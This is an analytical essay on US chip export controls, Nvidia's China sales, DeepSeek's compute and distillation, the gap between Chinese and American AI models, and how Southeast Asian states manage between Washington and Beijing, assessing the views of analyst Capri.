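Rare earths also became part of the dispute over Nvidia. In 2018, Trump eased a ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE during trade talks, so CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* goes too far in claiming that American officials never used to treat export controls as bargaining chips. The bargaining over controls went much further in 2025.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits that the Biden administration set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales to China, but in July it said it would grant the licences. Capri attacked the reversal that August in a *Straits Times* article, which NUS BizBeat republished. He cited industry claims that the H20 had more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips. Some analysts thought it was better than Nvidia's restricted H100 at inference, which means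 running AI models that are already trained. Capri wrote that the decision, if it stood, would be "a major coup" for China's techno-nationalists.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by arguing that China's developers should become reliant on American technology. In Capri's account of the argument, an "addiction" to American chips would lead China to stop trying to design and make its own. Capri wrote that the remarks met with incredulity, and he suspected lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become an unofficial go-between for the two governments. He also thought that China's restrictions on rare earths had probably helped Huang persuade Trump. In July, Lutnick had similarly described the chip sales as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets.

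Capri was more relaxed about lobbying in 2020 than in 2025. In 2020 he wrote that it might be the chip industry's best near-term hope, and he called the companies' success in the ZTE case an encouraging precedent. But he also stressed open procedures, such as published notices that let any company comment on a proposed rule. In 2025 he objected to a small circle of executives having direct access to the White House, and to the arbitrary decisions that might result.

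On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The formal rule followed in January 2026, which is when Semafor dates the approval. By 13 May Nvidia had sold no H200s in China. The lack of sales casts doubt on Lutnick's theory, which assumes that China wants the chips enough to become dependent on them. It also makes Capri's alarm look premature, because China can't use chips it hasn't received to speed up its AI development.

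Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month at the last minute. In CNA's *From barbecue diplomacy to AI deals* (2026), published on 8 June, Capri called Huang "the consummate techno-diplomat" and praised his handling of leaders in Washington, Beijing, Taiwan and South Korea. The label fits Capri's concept of tech diplomacy only loosely, because the concept involves advancing a national agenda and Huang was advancing Nvidia's. Capri had warned the year before that what was good for Nvidia and China could be bad for the United States. On 12 November Huang resigned amid a scandal, and the balancing act between rival capitals collapsed, in the words of FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

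That same month the Commerce Department issued the largest technology control of Trump's second term, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the American research firm Rhodium Group. Chinese AI developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which gave them the computing power without importing the chips. The new rule closes that gap, adds licence requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and the rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rentals suggest that Chinese demand for Nvidia's hardware persisted even while H200 sales were zero.

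### Do the controls work?

Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He recommends narrow restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation, which is close to what Capri wrote in 2021. Sceptics add that controls can strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. In the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, one result was that China tried harder to build its own. That is hard to prove, since Beijing had been funding chipmakers for decades and might have tried harder anyway.

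Supporters of strict controls can accept that the effect is temporary. According to Rhodium Group, the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks believe the United States has a limited window in which to use its lead in computing power. Their reasoning is that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, might give whoever gets there first a decisive advantage. If they are right, delaying China by a few years could outweigh almost any drawback of the controls. Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development, and argue that tighter controls would only push China towards self-reliance faster. If progress is gradual, the long-run growth of China's chip industry matters more than a short delay.

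Rhodium Group also estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under each policy.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms rent American computing power through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

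Strict controls make a large difference by 2030 if China's chipmakers struggle, and a much smaller one if they succeed. Even if Huang is entirely right that strict controls cause the fast expansion and that deals would have prevented it, the American advantage in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would still have produced the larger lead in 2027. On these figures, controls could backfire only after 2030 or through harms that the ratios leave out, such as lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Rhodium Group expects neither policy in full, because fear of retaliation and technology executives' shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to one.

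## AI competition, divided supply chains and Southeast Asia

Capri's interest in AI grows out of his interest in chips. He told ECIPE that semiconductors are central to the twelve strategic technologies in his book, and he calls their connection with AI the "semiconductor-AI nexus". Companies train large AI models on thousands of advanced chips in data centres, which customers reach through cloud services and undersea cables. A government that can withhold the chips therefore has some power over the models and services that run on them.

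The twelve technologies also include quantum computing, hypersonics, biotechnology, aerospace and advanced energy. Capri told ITIF that China wants to lead the world in all twelve and that the book has roughly a chapter on each. China's Made in China 2025 plan named ten priority sectors, so the list of twelve is probably Capri's. The chapter on AI is about an arms race, and Capri thinks AI also makes stolen military secrets more valuable. He told the US-ASEAN Business Council that a country that has hacked American defence contractors can use supercomputers and generative AI to develop new technology from what it took. He gave no example of a weapon developed this way.

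### Surveillance, disinformation and shared rules

Capri's stated worries about AI and digital technology mostly concern the people who use them. He sees large technology companies as strategic assets that governments need for their AI infrastructure but must also regulate because of disinformation, foreign influence campaigns and harm to mental health. He also disapproves of the "techno-authoritarian" way China scores its citizens. His example, Sesame Credit, is a commercial scheme run by an Alibaba affiliate, and the bans on buying airline tickets that he mentions come mainly from court blacklists of people who don't pay their debts. Despite his disapproval, he expects some governments to limit online anonymity to deal with fraud and fake news.

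Capri told ITIF that allies should work together on rules as well as technology, since democracies can misuse technology too. He didn't say what the rules should contain. His views on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) are unknown. He said nothing about either in his 2025 interviews with the Business Council, ITIF and ECIPE or in his August 2025 *Straits Times* article.

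### What DeepSeek did with its chips

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the hardest case for the semiconductor-AI nexus. It released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost more than US$600 billion of its market value in one day. Investors feared that advanced chips might matter less than they had assumed if a Chinese lab could nearly match American models with fewer and weaker chips.

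In February 2025 Capri agreed that a real breakthrough of this kind would be a "game changer", but doubted that it had happened. He said DeepSeek had taken "open source" ChatGPT data and distilled it, and had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia chips. He added that many people thought the company depended on Nvidia more than it admitted.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Capri was probably right that DeepSeek did this, but ChatGPT's answers were not open source, and using them to train a competitor would breach OpenAI's terms. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls the evidence "quite strong", partly because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) goes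 further and accuses DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026).

Capri's figure of 10,000 chips has a factual basis but is, if anything, too low. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before Washington restricted them. DeepSeek then trained V3, the model that preceded R1, on H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with connections between chips slow enough to satisfy the 2022 export controls, and could legally sell it there until October 2023. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

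CSIS also explains the famous figure of US$5.6 million for training V3. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of US$2 an hour. The figure covers only the final successful training run, not the experiments before it.

Capri's main conclusion holds, since DeepSeek did not show that a lab can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. He also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

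But distillation and a stockpile don't explain everything. Western researchers have reproduced DeepSeek's techniques, some of which were new. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that Chinese labs had found a way to use much less computing power for "attention", the calculation in which a model compares each piece of text with all the others. He thought they found it because they were short of computing power. CSIS responds to this kind of argument by saying that American labs were pursuing efficiency anyway and can apply any published shortcut to far more chips.

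### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap has narrowed since Capri spoke. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, took to match a score that a proprietary model had already reached. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

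Other tests have shown larger gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder to train for.

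In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that, with Kimi K3, the assumed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

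A fair estimate of the gap in general ability between public models in late 2026 is about three months. The gap is probably wider for the hardest tasks, and American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

A small gap doesn't refute Capri, because the source of the Chinese models' abilities also matters. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate "homegrown" capabilities from those that come from the United States, such as through distillation or smuggled chips. They ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. If Chinese labs would then slow down too, Washington has more leverage than the three-month gap suggests. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes.

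Capri says barriers to entry in advanced AI "remain steep", but the nexus is a better guide to who can build advanced AI than to who can use it. A company that wants to build a leading model does face steep barriers. A government or business that only wants to use one can download a model about three months behind the best. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told *Fortune* that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American price.

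### Three layers of trade

Capri expects companies and governments to reorganise the world economy over five to ten years without full deglobalisation. He told ITIF that trade was settling into three layers. The top layer consists of strategic goods, such as Nvidia's H200 chip, whose supply chains he expects to keep splitting into an American and a Chinese system. The bottom layer consists of ordinary consumer goods, such as cheap toasters, and few officials care who makes them.

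Between them is a "gray zone" of thousands of dual-use products that companies trade in large volumes until a new Entity List entry or a crisis over Taiwan stops the trade overnight. Capri named no products here, but thermal cameras would fit, since both firefighters and armies use them. He thinks supply chain managers will be especially valuable in this zone. Companies can plan around an existing ban, but in the gray zone they have to guess which sales will become illegal.

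When ITIF recorded the interview on 18 April 2025, American tariffs fit this forecast poorly. They had reached 145% on most Chinese goods, but Washington had just exempted smartphones and computers from most of that, so a Chinese toaster faced a much higher tariff than a Chinese laptop. Capri conceded that tariffs at this level would, if they lasted, lead to rapid decoupling in almost everything. The two governments cut them in May. His layers reflect the concerns of security officials, but a president concerned about trade deficits may restrict trade in the bottom layer most.

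Trade figures for 2025 support the broader forecast. According to Chinese customs, exports to the United States fell by about 20%, but China's total exports rose by more than 5% and its exports to Southeast Asia by about 13%. That looks much more like reorganisation than deglobalisation. Some of the exports to Southeast Asia were parts for products that factories there sold to Americans, so the fall in direct trade overstates how far the two economies have separated. The totals are weaker evidence for the three layers, because they cover all goods, not only chips, and tariffs drove much of the change.

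### Two blocs and Pax Silica

In April 2025, Capri told ITIF that the world would fracture into several groups, with Europe and Canada trying to revive free trade under WTO rules and Trump's America possibly left out. In June, he told ECIPE that critical supply chains would instead divide between two blocs, with China and Russia on one side and the "G7-plus" on the other.

Pax Silica, an American initiative announced in December 2025, is the best test so far of the two-bloc version. It aims to build a supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished electronics, that does not depend on China. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts list twelve signatories as of early 2026 in *Pax Silica*: Australia, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

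The existence of such a group supports Capri, but its membership fits the "G7-plus" poorly. Only three of the G7 countries had signed, alongside two Gulf monarchies and India, which buys much of its oil and many of its weapons from Russia. Taiwan and the Netherlands took part without signing. Byrappa and colleagues divide the supply chain into twelve steps and put China ahead in five, including the refining of rare earths. They credit Pax Silica with the other seven, but acknowledge that Taiwan dominates two of those, advanced chipmaking and advanced packaging, and that the Netherlands dominates a third, manufacturing equipment. The signatories themselves therefore lead in only four.

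Companies are helping to build an American bloc. In the article that NUS BizBeat republished, Capri wrote that Washington was moving from blocking Chinese companies to promoting "Made-by-America" technology stacks abroad. Such a stack might combine Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and undersea cables funded by Google or Meta. American officials present these stacks to other governments as a safe alternative to Chinese systems, and Capri expected the Trump administration to push them through trade deals, using both encouragement and coercion.

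Capri told CNA in June 2026 that Nvidia was practising "strategic friendshoring" in South Korea and Taiwan, concentrating its supply chain in friendly countries. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced processors. South Korea is also a large customer, with more than 260,000 of Nvidia's best chips on order for its government and companies. Lin William Cong, a finance professor at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that relying on two places is also a weakness. Friendshoring protects Nvidia from hostile suppliers, but its friendly suppliers could still be attacked because both places are close to a possible war.

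### Southeast Asia's middle-tier countries

Capri uses the term "middle-tier countries" for states that are central to supply chains but are not major powers. In Southeast Asia, he names Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. These countries have gained from the US-China rivalry as multinationals have moved production there from China and Chinese companies have followed to stay close to foreign customers. Malaysia, which has attracted foreign electronics companies since the 1970s, packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips and has become a popular place to build data centres.

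The same investment exposes these countries to American rules. A Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips depends on US export policy, and the rules can affect which foreign nationals may work there and where its data may go. Chinese-owned factories attract suspicion that they exist to get around tariffs or controls.

Capri illustrates where this can lead with G42, an AI company in the UAE that "had to choose between the US and China". Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in it. Capri expects Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore to face similar choices. Malaysia had an early experience of this in May 2025. A week after Washington warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could breach American export controls, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on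 Huawei's chips. The minister's office withdrew the remarks within about a day.

The G42 case was narrower than Capri's phrase suggests. The company chose an American stack and gave up Chinese technology in the layer of trade that Washington cares about most, but the UAE remained a large trading partner of China and a member of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

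### Singapore and Nvidia's chips

Singapore shows how hard it is to tell ordinary business from evasion of export controls. In early 2025 it accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through companies there. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry replied in its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) that the 22% reflected where Nvidia sent its bills. Nvidia described shipments to Singapore as "insignificant" in a regulatory filing. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Texas through a Singapore subsidiary, the sale counts as Singapore revenue.

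That explanation is sound, but it doesn't rule out the diversion of restricted chips through Singapore. According to CSIS, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue for the full financial year to Singapore and shipped 2% there. Nvidia's revenue that year was about US$130 billion, so the 2% was still about US$2.6 billion of goods. The billing figures also can't show whether a chip stayed at its first destination. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry cited Nvidia's statement that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek got restricted products from Singapore, but Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so.

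Weeks later, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The transactions totalled about US$390 million, and officials said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Both governments had reason to act, because they could lose access to the chips their data centres need if they became known for smuggling. CSIS suggests that Singapore was also worried about the Biden administration's plan, since withdrawn, to limit chip exports to all but a few close allies.

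Chinese companies could use the chips abroad without smuggling them. Capri noted that ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud were moving regional headquarters and data centres to "neutral places" such as Singapore and Malaysia. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Such rentals were largely legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, which puts part of Southeast Asia's data-centre business at risk regardless of what the region's governments decide.

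### Keeping ties with both sides

Capri advises Southeast Asian governments to deal directly with large technology companies as well as with Washington, or in his words to "navigate both Team Trump and Team Tech". This advice is practical because Microsoft or Nvidia can decide where to put a data centre, how many engineers to train and which local suppliers to use, and a government that waits for a formal trade agreement may miss the investment. But companies cannot issue export licences, and Microsoft's investment in G42 went ahead because the American government supported it.

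The advice is also in tension with Capri's complaint, in the same article, that a few executives' access to the White House was producing opaque and arbitrary decisions. A small state that relies on those executives takes on the same risk, and has less power than Washington to protect itself when one of them falls out of favour. Direct dealing with executives makes more sense as a supplement to tech diplomacy between governments than as a way to bypass it.

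Capri says Southeast Asian countries aim to "avoid a binary choice" and trade with as many partners as possible. So far they have mostly succeeded. Singapore signed Pax Silica and still hosts Chinese technology companies. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025, and two days later the Southeast Asian countries signed an upgraded free-trade agreement with China in Kuala Lumpur. Washington and Beijing both have reasons to tolerate this, since American companies need the region's factories and Chinese companies need its markets.

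Choosing between the United States and China is hardest to avoid with AI chips, but even a technology stack doesn't have to come from one country. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the Chinese model on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. A Malaysian company could do the same in an American-owned data centre. It would still need Washington's permission for the chips, but not for the model.
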